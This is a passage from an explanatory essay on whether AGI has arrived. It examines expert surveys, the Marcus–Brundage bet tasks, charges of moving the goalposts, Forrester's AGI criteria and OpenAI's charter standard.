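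Eight successes must include at least two from the hardest group, so nearly every human would fail. The bet is still fair, because Marcus and Brundage treat success as strong evidence of generality and do not say that a system that falls short lacks general intelligence. Roytburg's article obscures this distinction by presenting the tasks, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, as things a well-educated adult can do.

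### What surveys asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey provides little evidence about whether AGI exists now. Its question concerned only one route to AGI, scaling the approaches of early 2025, so a respondent could consistently doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect AGI soon from some new method. The result is therefore not an expert verdict that AGI is far away, though it is often taken for one. The answers also came 18 months before Astra, and it is debatable whether a model that reasons at length, uses tools and keeps notes is the product of scaling those approaches.

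The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers collectively gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks.

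A more recent survey, which Halperin helped run, covered groups ranging from ordinary people to AI researchers. Most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Roytburg's article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. Half a point of extra growth would make an economy about 10 percent larger after 20 years, a large gain but far less than Altman and Amodei have predicted. Like bond prices, these answers are about AI's effects, so they don't show whether the respondents would call today's systems generally intelligent.

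### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. The complaint against skeptics is an old one, known as the AI effect. Once a machine does something that people thought required intelligence, they decide that it didn't. Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between machines and humans after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared.

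Some of this redrawing was reasonable. People had taken skill at chess as a sign of wider intelligence because the two tend to go together in humans. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without that wider intelligence, so chess was a bad test of it. Dropping the test was no more dishonest than dropping a medical test that gives false positives. The objection is fair when someone rejects a test only because a machine has passed it, without being able to say what the machine still lacks.

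Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from a consulting firm, similarly accuses Marcus of helping write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then shifting to ten tasks that look more like superintelligence. But the ten tasks came first. Marcus published them in 2024 and the definition in 2025. Still, the two standards are very different, and a critic who can choose between them after seeing a model's results has an advantage.

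Forrester declares that AGI is here, using criteria it published in August 2025. Setting the criteria in advance was good practice, but they are lenient. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains, yet to reach the first of its four stages, a system only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Many people would call that a narrow system. Forrester also sells advice on AI, and its article ends by inviting clients to book a session.

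The charge that AI companies lower the bar has better support. Musser writes that the leading laboratories have been trying to collapse the distinction between human and machine that earlier researchers kept redrawing. Huang first accepted a billion-dollar company as the standard, even if the company did not last, and later offered no standard. OpenAI's charter set a standard based on paid work, but in 2026 the company's president left the decision to users.

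However, Willison found that the wording of OpenAI's charter had not changed since at least March 2019, which makes it one of the oldest unchanged standards in the dispute. It is unclear whether Astra meets that standard, because the model has no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work.
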